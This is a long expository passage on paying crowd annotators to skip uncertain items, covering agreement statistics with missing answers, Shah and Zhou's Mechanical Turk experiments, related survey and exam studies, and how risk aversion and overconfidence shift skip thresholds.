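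Skips can even lower agreement while improving the answers. Suppose both forced-choice annotators say "no" whenever they are in doubt, which is right for half of the hard items. They agree on all 40 hard items, so overall agreement is 94.3%, but only 77% of their answers are correct. With a skip option, agreement falls to 90.5% and accuracy among the answers given rises to 95%. James argues that high agreement shows that annotators are consistent, but not that they are measuring the right thing. He adds that tight deadlines can inflate agreement by pushing people towards superficial judgements.

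### Agreement with missing answers

Cohen's kappa needs an answer from both annotators on every item, and Fleiss' kappa, its extension to larger groups, needs the same number of answers for each item. Researchers therefore often turn to Krippendorff's alpha when some answers are missing:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between answers to the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if answers were assigned to items at random. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case with four observers and 12 items. Of the 48 possible answers, 7 are missing. One item has a single answer, which he drops because there is nothing to compare it with. That leaves 40 answers, and alpha is 0.743.

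An item with $m$ answers gets a weight of $m$ in the observed disagreement, as long as $m$ is at least two. If four people answer an easy item and only two answer a hard one, the easy item counts twice as much. If only one person answers the hard item, it doesn't count.

Alpha can handle missing data, as researchers often say, in the sense that they can calculate it despite gaps, but it does not estimate the missing answers. In the 60/40 example, alpha is 0.49 under forced choice and 0.81 when both annotators skip the hard items, the same as kappa to two decimals. It is still 0.81 if only one annotator skips them, because the other annotator's answers to those items, including her 18 expected errors, have nothing to be compared with and are left out of the calculation.

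An alternative is to count "skip" as a third answer. In the example, this raises agreement to 94.3% and kappa to 0.91, because the annotators also agree about which items are hard. In *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019) found that treating missing ratings as a regular category made kappa heavily biased in many of their simulations. They recommend dropping every item with a missing rating if ratings are missing either completely at random or not at random. But in the 60/40 example, dropping those items gives a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.49 if every item had been answered, so the advice is unreliable when people skip items they find hard.

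Newer methods do not necessarily deal with this problem. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss' kappa to items with different numbers of ratings, and distinguishes ratings lost through unforeseen circumstances from ratings left out by design. A skip is neither, because the requester asked for the rating and the annotator chose not to give it.

Öhman and colleagues give an example of this kind of selection. Three annotators labelled emotions in 1,677 passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, but one of them labelled only 184. On a scale from 0 to 1, her overlap with the first annotator was 0.08 over the whole book and 0.39 on the passages she had labelled. An earlier analysis, *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), took the difference as a sign that she was not inherently inconsistent and that her blanks were missing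 data.

That seems right about the blanks, but Öhman and colleagues also checked the other two annotators. Their overlap with each other rose from 0.38 to 0.49 on the same 184 passages, so the passages she labelled were ones on which other people agreed more too. Öhman and colleagues therefore decline to call the higher figures corrected agreement. The study covers one book with three annotators, and nobody was paid for skipping, but any requester with three annotators can make the same comparison.

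Skips can also make a high agreement figure hard to interpret. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about persuasion and manipulation in teenagers' communication, reports a kappa of 0.914 for whether the persuasion led to compliance, but cautions that this figure comes from a reduced set of texts because annotators often chose "hard to assess". In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), physicians judging medical answers could abstain if they lacked the expertise, and did so more on questions they found difficult. The consensus labels came from a majority of those who did not abstain, so labels on difficult questions could rest on fewer opinions.

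Requesters sometimes remove items themselves after annotators have labelled them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgements for each pair of model responses. They removed a pair if any annotator said that neither response was valid, kept the three judgements that agreed most on each remaining pair, and dropped pairs on which even these three differed widely. The published weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, is 0.890, and they attribute this partly to the filtering. The figure describes only the filtered dataset, so it can't be used to estimate how often two people would agree on a new comparison.

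A simple approach is to report agreement both with and without skipped items, as *An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions* does with cases that raters called "unassessable". The paper also classes a case as extreme disagreement if one rater calls it unassessable and another gives a verdict.

### Consistency on repeated items

A requester can also show an annotator the same item twice, some time apart, and count how often she gives the same answer. This needs neither an answer key nor a second annotator, so it is useful for preference data, where two people may legitimately disagree. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate AI agents, warns against confusing this kind of consistency with agreement between raters. It found four papers that had applied inter-rater measures to repeated runs of a single model, with no second rater.

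If the annotator in the example judges each item afresh the second time, she repeats her answer on 74.5% of items under forced choice and on 90.5% of the remaining items when she skips the hard ones. As before, the increase comes entirely from leaving out hard items. Her actual consistency could be higher, because she may remember her first answer or make the same mistakes twice by misreading the guidelines the same way.

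When an annotator sees some items twice and can skip them, the requester should check whether her answers agree and also count the items she skips one time and answers the other. A few such items are expected when her confidence is close to the skip threshold. Many may mean she is using the option haphazardly, which the requester could not detect from the consistency of her answers alone.

### Fair comparisons

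A fair test of a skip option gives the same items to annotators who can skip and annotators who can't, then scores the final labels on all of them, with a stated rule for items nobody answered. Comparing error rates on attempted items alone is unfair because the two groups have answered different items. Annotators who skip the hard items and get 95% right on the 60 easy ones look more accurate than forced-choice annotators, who get 79% right across all items. But the forced-choice annotators also get 95% right on those 60. In practice, people won't all skip the same items, so it is useful to ask for an unpaid best guess after each skip. If including those guesses brings accuracy back to 79%, the skip option has separated more reliable answers from less reliable ones without improving accuracy overall.

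Requesters who don't need a label for every item should compare accuracy at similar coverage, discarding doubtful answers under forced choice too. If a requester keeps only the items on which three forced-choice annotators all agree, he has about 62 labels, of which 94.1% are correct. A majority vote of three annotators who skip the hard items gives him 60 labels, of which 99.3% are correct. Skipping does better here even if a skip costs as much as an answer, although it did worse when every item needed a label.

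The two methods should also have equal budgets, including payments for skips. At 10 cents an answer and 7 cents a skip, three forced-choice annotators cost \$30 for the 100 items, and three who skip the 40 hard ones cost \$26.40. The \$3.60 saved could buy 12 expert labels at 30 cents each. If the experts are right 90% of the time and the other 28 hard items are labelled by coin flip, overall accuracy rises from 79.6% to 84.4%, which is higher than the 82.6% from forced choice.

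The test set has to include hard items. If requesters test only on items that annotators answered, or on gold questions chosen for their obvious answers, they will measure 95% accuracy for each annotator with and without the skip option and conclude that the option makes no difference. They may have to pay experts to establish the right answers to the hard items. This doesn't help with preference comparisons that have no right answer.

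## Did paid skips improve labels in experiments?

The main evidence comes from Shah and Zhou, who tested their multiplicative rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk between June and October 2013. Labels improved in most of their comparisons, but they changed the pay, the interface and the instructions together, so it is hard to tell how much the reward for skipping contributed. Two studies from 2015 help a little with this question. One offered an "unsure" option, with no mention of a reward for using it, and the other paid survey respondents for saying "don't know".

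### Nine tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou ran nine tasks, each under three conditions. In the baseline condition, annotators earned a fixed amount for each right answer on the gold questions and had no skip button. In the skip condition, they could mark "I'm not sure", and the multiplicative rule set their bonus. In the third condition, they could skip or answer at one of two confidence levels. Each task had 35 annotators per condition, which makes 945 annotator-task pairs. There may have been fewer than 945 people, since one person could do several tasks. Shah and Zhou admitted only annotators with at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate.

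The table shows the settings for the baseline and skip conditions. Bonuses are in cents and were paid on top of a fixed payment of 2 to 5 cents. An annotator earned the top bonus if she got every gold question right.

| Task | Questions | Options | Gold questions | Skip threshold | Top bonus, baseline | Top bonus, skip condition | Bonus for skipping everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 21 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 15 | 19.9 | 5.9 |
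| Licence plates | 18 | free text | 4 | 1/3 | 40 | 50.2 | 0.62 |
| Dog breeds | 85 | 10 | 7 | 1/2 | 56 | 99.8 | 0.78 |
| Heads of countries | 20 | 4 | 4 | 1/3 | 10 | 20.3 | 0.25 |
| Flags | 126 | 4 | 8 | 1/2 | 32 | 51.2 | 0.2 |
| Textures | 24 | 8 | 4 | 1/2 | 40 | 49.6 | 3.1 |
| Blurry film certificate | 11 | free text | 2 | 1/3 | 40 | 49.5 | 5.5 |
| Blurry play script | 12 | free text | 2 | 1/3 | 40 | 49.5 | 5.5 |
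| Audio clips | 10 | free text | 2 | 1/3 | 40 | 49.5 | 5.5 |

Some of these thresholds are low. With four options, an annotator's confidence in the most likely one is at least 25%, so in the heads-of-countries task the rule favoured skipping only when that confidence was between 25% and 33%. In the transcription tasks, it favoured answering whenever the annotator gave her reading more than a one-in-three chance of being right, even if she thought it was probably wrong.

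### What changed

Shah and Zhou present most of their results as bar charts, but the first version of their paper gives numbers for one, the bridge task. In that task, 7% of attempted answers were wrong in the skip condition, compared with 23% in the baseline. The two groups earned almost the same on average and took about the same time.

Across the nine tasks, the reported error rate on attempted questions was much lower in the skip and confidence conditions than in the baseline. Total pay was similar in all three, and in most tasks the new rules cost slightly less. The dog task shows how total pay can stay similar despite the larger top bonus. A worker who answers everything and is right 90% of the time averages about 50 cents in the baseline. Under the multiplicative rule, the same worker has a 48% chance of earning 99.8 cents, for an average of about 48 cents.

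In the confidence condition, answers that annotators marked with higher confidence were more often right. The error rate among attempted answers was higher than in the skip condition, as Shah and Zhou expected, because the middle confidence level adds doubtful answers.

The stronger evidence comes from the five multiple-choice tasks, where Shah and Zhou scored majority votes of 3 to 11 annotators on every question. The skip condition had less error in most of these comparisons, and in many the error fell by half or more.

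How much of the drop from 23% to 7% on the bridges could come from skipping alone? Suppose both groups knew equally much about bridges. A pure guess on a yes/no question is wrong half the time, so the skip group would have had to skip at least 37% of the photographs. Had they been made to guess on those, their overall error would have been

$$0.63 \times 7\% + 0.37 \times 50\% \approx 23\%.$$

The pay figures suggest that they did skip about that many. In the baseline, an annotator who is right 77% of the time averages a bonus of 11.55 cents. In the skip condition, if everyone answers a share $c$ of the questions and gets 93% of those right, each gold question multiplies the bonus by $(1-c) + 1.5 \times 0.93c$ on average. Three gold questions then give

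$$5.9 \times (1+0.395c)^3,$$

which equals 11.55 cents when $c$ is about 63%. This is a rough estimate. Shah and Zhou only say that pay was "almost equal", and if total pay in the skip condition differed from the baseline by 10% either way, the skip rate could be anywhere from 24% to 50%. Annotators also differ from one another. Still, the figures fit a simple story in which the skip group was no better at recognising the bridge and just stopped handing in its guesses.

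### Why some crowds gain more than others

Shah and Zhou also simulated yes/no questions, in both the conference version and the later journal paper. For each annotator and question, they drew a confidence $p$ from one of five distributions. The annotator was right with probability $p$, and in the skip condition skipped whenever $p$ was below 0.75. Shah and Zhou took a majority vote, broke ties at random and averaged over 50,000 trials.

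Skipping helped most when confidence was either 50% or 100%, with equal chances. Researchers call this the hammer-spammer distribution, because the annotator either knows the answer or guesses at random. It is useful to compare it with another of their five distributions, in which confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Average accuracy is 75% in both cases, so forced choice gives the same majority-vote error. A direct calculation from their description gives these error rates:

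| Annotators per question | Forced choice, either crowd | Skips, certain or guessing | Skips, evenly spread confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.6% | 6.3% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 3.7% |

When each annotator is either certain or guessing at random, the threshold makes all the guessers skip and leaves only correct answers, so the skips lose no information. The final label can be wrong only if every annotator skips. With three annotators, that happens one time in eight, and the random tie-break is then wrong half the time, so 6.3% of final labels are wrong.

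In a crowd with evenly spread confidence, the people who skip would have been right 62.5% of the time on average, so skipping loses some useful information, and the people who answer are still wrong 12.5% of the time. Skipping also leaves fewer votes and more ties. With three annotators, it makes the result slightly worse, although Shah and Zhou report that the skip setting consistently did better. With five or more, skipping helps, but far less than it does for the other crowd.

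In a second set of simulations, they let actual accuracy vary around the annotator's stated confidence, counted each tie as 0.4 of an error, and reported very similar results. The tie scoring alone lowers the error rate from 16.2% to 14.1%, which is better than forced choice.

A real crowd is probably somewhere between these two. A photograph of a famous bridge may split people into those who recognise it and those who don't, while a blurry line of text will leave many people partly sure. The simulated annotators also followed the threshold exactly, so the simulations can't show whether the payment would get real people to follow it.

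### The button, the instructions or the money?

In the bridge task, the skip condition changed several things at once. Annotators got a skip button, were asked directly to use it when unsure, and were told that a single wrong gold answer would lose them their whole bonus. Annotators in the baseline condition were told only that each correct gold answer earned 5 cents.

The request alone could have produced many skips. An annotator who wants to do a good job, or fears that the requester will reject her work, may comply without working out which choice pays more.

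The new pay rule could also have made people more careful with the questions they did answer. For someone who has answered two gold bridge questions correctly, the third is worth 5 cents in the baseline. Under the multiplicative rule, a right answer brings her bonus to 19.9 cents and a wrong one reduces it to nothing. That gives her about four times as much incentive to look closely at the photograph, even without a skip button. The top bonus was also higher in the skip condition in all nine tasks, which may have made people more careful too.

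A few extra groups would have separated these effects. One group could have had the skip button and the request to use it but kept the baseline pay, so that a skip earned nothing. Comparing it with the forced-choice group would have shown the effect of the button and the request without the reward. To measure the effect of the reward, Shah and Zhou would have needed several groups that differed only in the payment for a skip, with the same button, instructions and pay for right and wrong answers.

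Shah and Zhou call their study preliminary. They wanted to see whether the rules could work in practice, how they affected label error, and whether workers were unhappy with them. The workers' comments were positive. But a worker who meets a rule for a handful of tasks and a few cents is unlikely to understand it fully, and Shah and Zhou would not expect moderate changes in the amounts to alter the results much. If they are right, the experiments give little support to the exact formula for the skip payment. Annotators would have behaved in much the same way at a threshold of 1/2 or 2/3, so they were responding to something cruder, perhaps just "don't answer if you're unsure, because mistakes are expensive".

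They argue that the theory matters more once workers have had time to learn the rule or look for ways to game it. This is plausible, but testing it would take an experiment in which the same people work under the rule for weeks.

The groups may also have differed from the start. Mechanical Turk workers choose their own tasks, so people who dislike losing a whole bonus could have avoided the skip condition. In the first version of the paper, Shah and Zhou argue that this did not happen, since workers took up and finished the tasks in almost the same time in all three conditions. This is weak evidence because different groups can easily finish at the same speed. Random assignment would have dealt with the problem more directly.

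### An unsure option without a reward

In *Active Learning from Crowds with Unsure Option*, Zhong, Tang and Zhou (2015) studied active learning with annotators who can say "I'm unsure". They mention no payment for doing so. (This Zhou is not Shah's co-author.) In active learning, a program chooses the items it most needs labels for, and in this study it also chooses which annotator to ask.

The researchers invited five people from their university to sort 1,000 tweets into four topics: jobs, music, the British royal wedding and the killing of Osama bin Laden. Each tweet's hashtag served as the right answer.

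| Annotator | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Coverage | Attempted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 22 | 398 | 60.2% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 732 | 33 | 235 | 76.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 660 | 73 | 267 | 73.3% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 425 | 89 | 486 | 51.4% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 741 | 47 | 212 | 78.8% | 6.0% |

All five annotators used the skip option often, on 32% of tweets overall. Zhong and colleagues conclude that without it, many poor labels could have got into the data. If the annotators had picked one of the four topics at random whenever they were unsure, the error rate would have risen from 7.8% of the answers they gave to about 29% of all answers. They would probably have done better than random, because someone who is unsure may still be able to rule out a topic such as the royal wedding. The annotators weren't asked for a best guess when they skipped, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

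The annotator who skipped most was also the least accurate on the tweets she did answer, perhaps because she found the task harder than the others did. So a requester can't take frequent skipping as a sign that the remaining answers are good.

The comparison with forced choice comes only from simulations. Zhong and colleagues took three standard datasets and created ten artificial annotators, each an expert on one cluster of items. The annotators were right 90% to 100% of the time on their own cluster and, under forced choice, 50% to 60% of the time elsewhere. When they could answer "unsure", they did so for every item outside their cluster. Existing active-learning methods then received far fewer wrong labels, even though they discarded the "unsure" replies. But this result follows from the set-up, because the artificial annotators always know when an item is outside their expertise. About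 four-fifths of replies in the simulations were "unsure", well above the rate among the real annotators.

Zhong and colleagues also designed a program that uses "unsure" replies to learn which annotator to ask about which kind of item. It produced the most accurate classifier in both the simulations and the tweet experiment. In the tweet experiment, every method used answers from people who had the unsure option, so the result supports using "unsure" replies but doesn't test whether offering the option beats forced choice. Zhong and colleagues say falsely confident annotators are a weakness of the program, since it treats anyone who answers as reliable.

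This small study shows that some people will admit uncertainty without a reward, but it doesn't measure what a reward would add. However, the five annotators were invited helpers at a university, and strangers who earn a few cents for each right answer have more reason to guess.

### Paying people to say "don't know"

Political scientists have run a closer test of paying for skips. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked whether American Democrats and Republicans answer factual questions about politics so differently because they believe different things or because they want to support their party.

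In the first experiment, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), a control group simply answered the questions. A second group answered the same questions for a chance to win an Amazon gift card, and each right answer improved their odds. The gap between the parties was smaller in the second group. The reward covered only right answers, so respondents who didn't know an answer still had a reason to guess.

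Bullock and colleagues report that the gap between the parties shrank sharply in the second experiment, which added small payments for "don't know" to those for right answers. They conclude that partisan differences in factual belief may be more illusory than real, and that Americans often recognise how little they know about politics. Bullock later made a stronger claim in Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters’ Perception of the Facts?*, saying that the gap collapses with even the slightest encouragement to say "I don't know".

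Survey respondents have a motive that people labelling bridges usually lack, because they enjoy giving the answer that flatters their party. Suppose a right answer pays 10 cents, "don't know" pays 3 cents, and a respondent values backing her party at 2 cents. If she has no idea which of four options is right, each is worth 2.5 cents on average, so without the party motive she would take the 3 cents. But her party's answer is worth 4.5 cents to her in total, so she will give it unless "don't know" pays more than that. A requester who bases the skip payment on confidence alone will set it too low for people who have other reasons to answer.

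These experiments measured the gap between two groups' answers, which can shrink without the answers becoming more accurate. Suppose 70% of one party and 40% of the other give a certain answer, and half of each party then switches to "don't know" regardless of what they believe. The gap among all participants falls from 30 points to 15, although nobody has changed their mind. Among those who still answer, the gap is still 30 points and the answers are no more accurate. The smaller gap is therefore good evidence that people will stop giving some answers when they are paid for "don't know", but researchers have to check how many of the remaining answers are correct to learn whether those answers are better.

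## Do people skip at the confidence level the payment intends?

People use a skip option when it pays or when the requester asks them to, but we can't infer from this how sure they were when they skipped. The payment rules work as designed for an annotator who maximises her average pay, knows how likely she is to be right and understands what each choice earns. Real annotators fall short of this in several ways. Fear of losing a bonus makes them skip questions they should answer, and overconfidence has the opposite effect.

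### Risk aversion

A risk-averse annotator prefers a sure 40 cents to an even chance of 80 cents or nothing. Economists describe her with a utility function $U$, which measures how much she values a given amount of pay and flattens as pay rises. She maximises her average utility instead of her average pay.

Take $U(x)=\sqrt{x}$, no minimum payment and the multiplicative rule with $T=0.75$. Let $B$ be the bonus she would end up with if she skipped the gold question in front of her. Skipping is worth $\sqrt{B}$ to her. Answering with confidence $p$ is worth $p\sqrt{B/T}$, because a right answer raises the bonus to $B/T$ and a wrong one leaves her nothing. She answers if

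$$p\sqrt{B/T} > \sqrt{B}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \sqrt{T} = \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.866.$$

$B$ cancels, so her threshold doesn't depend on the number of gold questions. The designer wanted answers from anyone at least 75% sure, but this annotator skips questions when her confidence is between 75% and 87%. If she is 90%, 80% and 60% sure on three gold questions, she answers only the first, though answering the first two would earn her more on average.

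Shah and Zhou correct for this by running the rule through the inverse of the utility function:

$$\text{pay} = U^{-1}\big(\kappa\,\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_G + U(\mu_{\min})\big), \qquad \kappa = \big(U(\mu_{\max})-U(\mu_{\min})\big)T^G.$$

The utility of this pay is the old product of scores plus a constant, so an annotator who maximises average utility again skips at $T$. If utility is the square root of pay, the correction amounts to squaring the product. With three gold questions, an 80-cent maximum and $T = 0.75$, the bonus starts at 14.24 cents instead of 33.75 and grows by 78% with each right answer instead of 33%. The original rule would pay the same amounts with a threshold of 0.5625, which is 0.75 squared.

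But someone who is not risk-averse will answer under the corrected rule whenever she is more than 56% sure. A crowd contains both risk-averse people and people who are not, so one payment rule can't give them all the same confidence threshold.

The effect of risk aversion depends on what the annotator counts as her money. Suppose there is one gold question, which pays 80 cents if right and 60 if skipped. If she thinks about that money alone, her threshold is 0.866. If she adds it to the \$10 she has already earned that day, her threshold falls to about 0.754, because the square root is nearly straight over the relevant range. So risk aversion of this kind should matter little for small bonuses unless people consider each one in isolation. A single large bonus is more of a concern, because people become more risk-averse as the stakes rise, according to earlier evidence cited by Hascher, Desai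 and Krajbich (2021) in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*.

Under the additive rule, the same annotator also has some guaranteed pay. If there are three gold questions and she skips the other two, she keeps 40 cents even if her answer is wrong, and her threshold is about 0.77.

### Losses and distorted probabilities

People are often cautious even about small amounts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In the theory, people also treat likely events as less likely than they are, and unlikely events as more likely. Geng, Li and Varshney (2019), in *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers*, worked out what such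 a person would do under the multiplicative rule.

They take the bonus the annotator currently expects, $Z$, as her reference point. Skipping leaves it unchanged and so has a value of zero. A right answer gains her $Z(1/T-1)$ and a wrong one loses her $Z$. She values a gain of $x$ at $x^\delta$ and a loss of $x$ at $-\beta x^\delta$, where $\beta$ measures how much more losses weigh. In place of a probability $p$ she uses the weight

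$$w(p) = \frac{p^\alpha}{\big(p^\alpha+(1-p)^\alpha\big)^{1/\alpha}}.$$

She answers if the weighted gain exceeds the weighted loss. The denominators of $w(p)$ and $w(1-p)$ are the same and cancel, and so does $Z$, which leaves

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \beta^{1/\alpha}\left(\frac{T}{1-T}\right)^{\delta/\alpha}.$$

The theorem in the paper has $\beta$ raised to $\delta/\alpha$, but its own payoff equation gives $1/\alpha$. The difference is small for typical values. Geng and colleagues take those from experiments by Tversky and others, which gave averages of 0.69 for $\alpha$, 2.25 for $\beta$ and 0.88 for $\delta$. Here is what each does to an intended threshold of 0.75:

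| Departure from maximising average pay | She skips when her confidence is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Shrinking sensitivity to larger amounts only ($\delta=0.88$) | 0.72 |
| Distorted probabilities only ($\alpha=0.69$) | 0.83 |
| Loss aversion only ($\beta=2.25$) | 0.87 |
| All three | 0.93 |

If the model is right, the typical annotator skips nearly every question she isn't sure of. Even at $T=1/2$, where skipping a yes/no question never pays more on average than answering it, she would skip whenever she was less than about 76% sure. To make her skip only when she was less than 75% sure, the designer would have to set $T$ to about 0.485.

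Some extra caution can help the requester. Geng and colleagues simulated crowds of 30 annotators answering three yes/no questions with $T=0.6$. Each annotator's confidence varied between 0.5 and a personal ceiling of 0.7 to 0.9. When annotators followed the intended threshold, the crowd got all three combined answers right 84.45% of the time. Geng and colleagues then made the annotators distort probabilities and raised their loss aversion step by step. Accuracy rose and then fell, peaking above 84.45%, so 0.6 was probably not the ideal threshold for that crowd. But too much caution can hurt the requester. At the average values above, the threshold would be about 0.84, and nearly three-quarters of these annotators would skip every question because their ceiling is lower than that.

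The parameters come from other experiments and the crowd is simulated, so none of this is evidence of how annotators behave. The threshold also depends on the reference point. Shah and Zhou's instructions presented the bonus as a starting balance, which encourages annotators to see the money as already theirs. If a requester instead described the same payments as prizes, starting from nothing, loss aversion would drop out of the calculation. The threshold would still fall only to about 0.90, because people with these values of $\alpha$ and $\delta$ strongly prefer a sure payment to a likely one.

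### Exams that penalise wrong answers

Exams have put people in this position for much longer than crowdsourcing has. Guessing on a multiple-choice test adds random error to the scores and makes them less reliable, so examiners often use formula scoring, which takes off marks for wrong answers. With $k$ options, a right answer typically earns 1 mark, a wrong one loses $1/(k-1)$ and a blank earns nothing. Putting these numbers into the one-question formula gives a threshold of

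$$\frac{0+\frac{1}{k-1}}{1+\frac{1}{k-1}} = \frac{1}{k}.$$

This is exactly the chance that a random guess is right. Leaving a blank therefore never raises a student's average score, and it lowers the score if she can rule out even one option.

Being too cautious can lose a student many marks. Suppose two equally knowledgeable students can each narrow 20 five-option questions down to two options. The one who guesses gains 3/8 of a mark per question on average, or 7.5 marks in total, while the one who leaves them blank gains nothing. Their scores therefore reflect willingness to guess as well as knowledge.

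The forum post *Shut Up And Guess* describes a student who refused on moral grounds to guess on a test that penalised wrong answers. The writer calculated that guessing on thirty questions carried only about a 2% risk of a net loss. The student guessed freely on a later exam without a penalty, and the writer suspected that the moral objection had been a cover for the fear of losing points. This is only an anecdote, but it shows a practical problem with payment rules, which is that an annotator who thinks guessing is dishonest may skip at 80% confidence without considering what the skip is worth.

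Budescu and Bar-Hillel's *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) analyses formula scoring as a decision problem and concludes that examiners should drop the penalty for wrong answers and just count right ones. Students then have no reason to leave blanks. The case for counting only right answers is that it still works when students have different motives, misjudge their own uncertainty or face odd questions.

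The same argument applies to skip payments, since a threshold is only useful if people can tell whether their confidence is above it. But guesses do more harm to a requester, who wants the labels themselves, than to an examiner, who wants to compare students and loses little from lucky guesses if everyone guesses. A requester could get some of the benefits of both allowing skips and requiring answers by making annotators answer every item and asking separately how sure they are.

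### Overconfidence

An annotator is well calibrated if she is right on 80% of the questions she feels 80% sure about. Suppose instead that she is right on only 65% of them. With $T=0.75$ she should skip these questions, but she has no way of knowing this, so she answers them.

With three such gold questions and an 80-cent maximum, she expects to average about 41 cents. She actually averages 22 cents, less than the 33.75 cents she would have earned by skipping all three. The payment rule lowers her pay for answering when she should have skipped, but it doesn't prevent the mistake, because she chooses according to how sure she feels.

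The annotator might learn from her pay that she is overconfident, but only slowly. She expects to win the 80 cents about half the time but wins it about 27% of the time, so over ten batches she would typically win three times instead of five. Someone who really did win about half the time would still get three wins or fewer about 15% of the time, so our annotator could easily blame bad luck.

Raising the threshold helps only up to a point. Suppose a worker answering yes/no questions always believes her advantage over a coin flip is twice what it really is. She then feels 80% sure when she is right 65% of the time, and completely certain when she is right 75% of the time. If the designer wants only answers that are at least 75% likely to be right, any threshold below 100% will let in some that are less likely to be right than that.

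Overconfidence can also hide the effects of loss aversion. The prospect-theory model predicts that an annotator will skip whenever she feels less than 93% sure, which is much more cautious than the payment intends. If she also believes her advantage over a 50% guess is twice what it really is, she will answer whenever her true chance of being right is above about 72%, close to the intended 75%. A sensible skip rate therefore doesn't prove that annotators understand the rule or know their own accuracy. The two errors may be cancelling out, and they could stop doing so on a different kind of task.

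Practice with feedback might improve calibration. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes exams in some decision analysis programmes where students give a probability for every option instead of marking one answer, and a scoring rule turns the probabilities into a grade. One common rule subtracts the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A student who is right 65% of the time then loses as many marks on average by saying 80% as by saying 50%, so her overconfidence cancels the benefit of knowing more than chance. A grade for each question would show her this much more clearly than a bonus that disappears after one mistake.

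### Skipping to save effort

An annotator's confidence also depends on how hard she looks. Suppose a glance at a photograph leaves her 60% sure and another 30 seconds would make her 90% sure. A right answer pays 10 cents and a wrong one nothing. Under forced choice, the extra 30 seconds raises her average pay from 6 cents to 9, which works out to \$3.60 an hour. If a skip pays 7.5 cents, the same effort raises her average pay only from 7.5 cents to 9, or \$1.80 an hour. If she could make \$3 an hour elsewhere, she would study the photograph under forced choice but skip it when skips are paid, even though the requester would prefer her to study it in both cases.

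Survey researchers have argued for decades about a similar option, "no opinion". Some held that it spares people without an opinion the pressure to invent one. Others thought it would encourage people to settle for an easy answer instead of thinking the question through. Krosnick and colleagues tested these views in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002), using nine experiments from three household surveys. People with the least education were the most likely to choose the option, and offering it reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. Many survey organisations now leave it out.

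Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested that practice on 4,810 Americans from an online panel. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave a randomly chosen half of them a "don't know" option. People who had the option used it for 38.5% of answers on the estate tax, 20% on the capital gains tax, and about 6% to 13% on the other policies. It raised the share of non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among people who knew least about politics, and by about 10 among those who knew most.

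If offering "don't know" removes random guesses, the remaining answers should move away from an even split. Across all eight policies they moved by only one point, which could easily be chance ($p=0.12$). Among the least knowledgeable respondents, though, answers shifted more on several questions. About half of this group favoured keeping the estate tax when they had to choose, compared with 39% of those who answered when "don't know" was available.

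Elkjær and Wlezien interpret this as evidence that some people answer at random when they can't opt out. But random answers can't easily explain the whole shift, because roughly nine in ten of the least knowledgeable would have to be guessing to raise 39% to about 49%. It seems more likely that some of them leaned towards keeping the tax when pressed, or that part of the difference is noise.

People who could choose "don't know" but still answered were surer of their answers than people without that option, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. This suggests that "don't know" mostly removed weaker answers. It doesn't show that anyone thought harder, because average confidence should rise whenever unsure people drop out.

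But some of the people who chose "don't know" may well have had a view. On the estate tax, 79% of those who answered, whether or not they were offered "don't know", said they were fairly or extremely sure. Even if all the unsure answers came from people who weren't offered it, only about a third of that group were unsure, less than the 38.5% who chose "don't know" when they could. So some people who would have chosen "don't know" must have said they were at least fairly sure when they had to answer. Either they exaggerated their confidence under pressure, or they had an opinion and would have taken the easier option. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and a requester can't either by counting skips.

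### Understanding the payment rule

Incentives work as intended only if annotators understand them, and they are very weak near the confidence threshold for skipping. If a skip is worth 7.5 cents and a right answer 10, an annotator who is 70% sure and answers anyway loses half a cent on average. If only one question in ten is gold, she loses a twentieth of a cent, so she has little reason to work out whether she should skip.

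In their instructions for the bridge task, Shah and Zhou advised annotators to skip when "not sure" but did not mention the intended threshold of 2/3. An annotator who followed this advice would have used her own meaning of "not sure", which could be anything from 55% to 95% confidence.

Hascher and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a more sophisticated incentive always produces better reports. They asked people to value snack foods in one of three ways and then choose between pairs of them. One group rated the snacks with no reward for accuracy. A second group rated them knowing they might receive whichever of two random snacks they rated higher. The third stated how much they would pay, under a rule that made it best to state the true amount. In both experiments, with 183 and 223 participants, the plain ratings predicted people's choices as well as the rewarded ratings did, and the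 stated prices predicted them worst.

In the first experiment, Hascher and colleagues followed published advice on explaining the pricing rule clearly, so poor instructions are not an obvious explanation. They point out that people may confuse such a rule with an ordinary auction and try to bid low, and that small departures from the true value cost almost nothing, as with the skip threshold. Prices also differ from ratings because someone may like a snack and still not want to spend money on it. The result therefore doesn't show that complexity alone caused the problem.

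### Annotators who consult a language model

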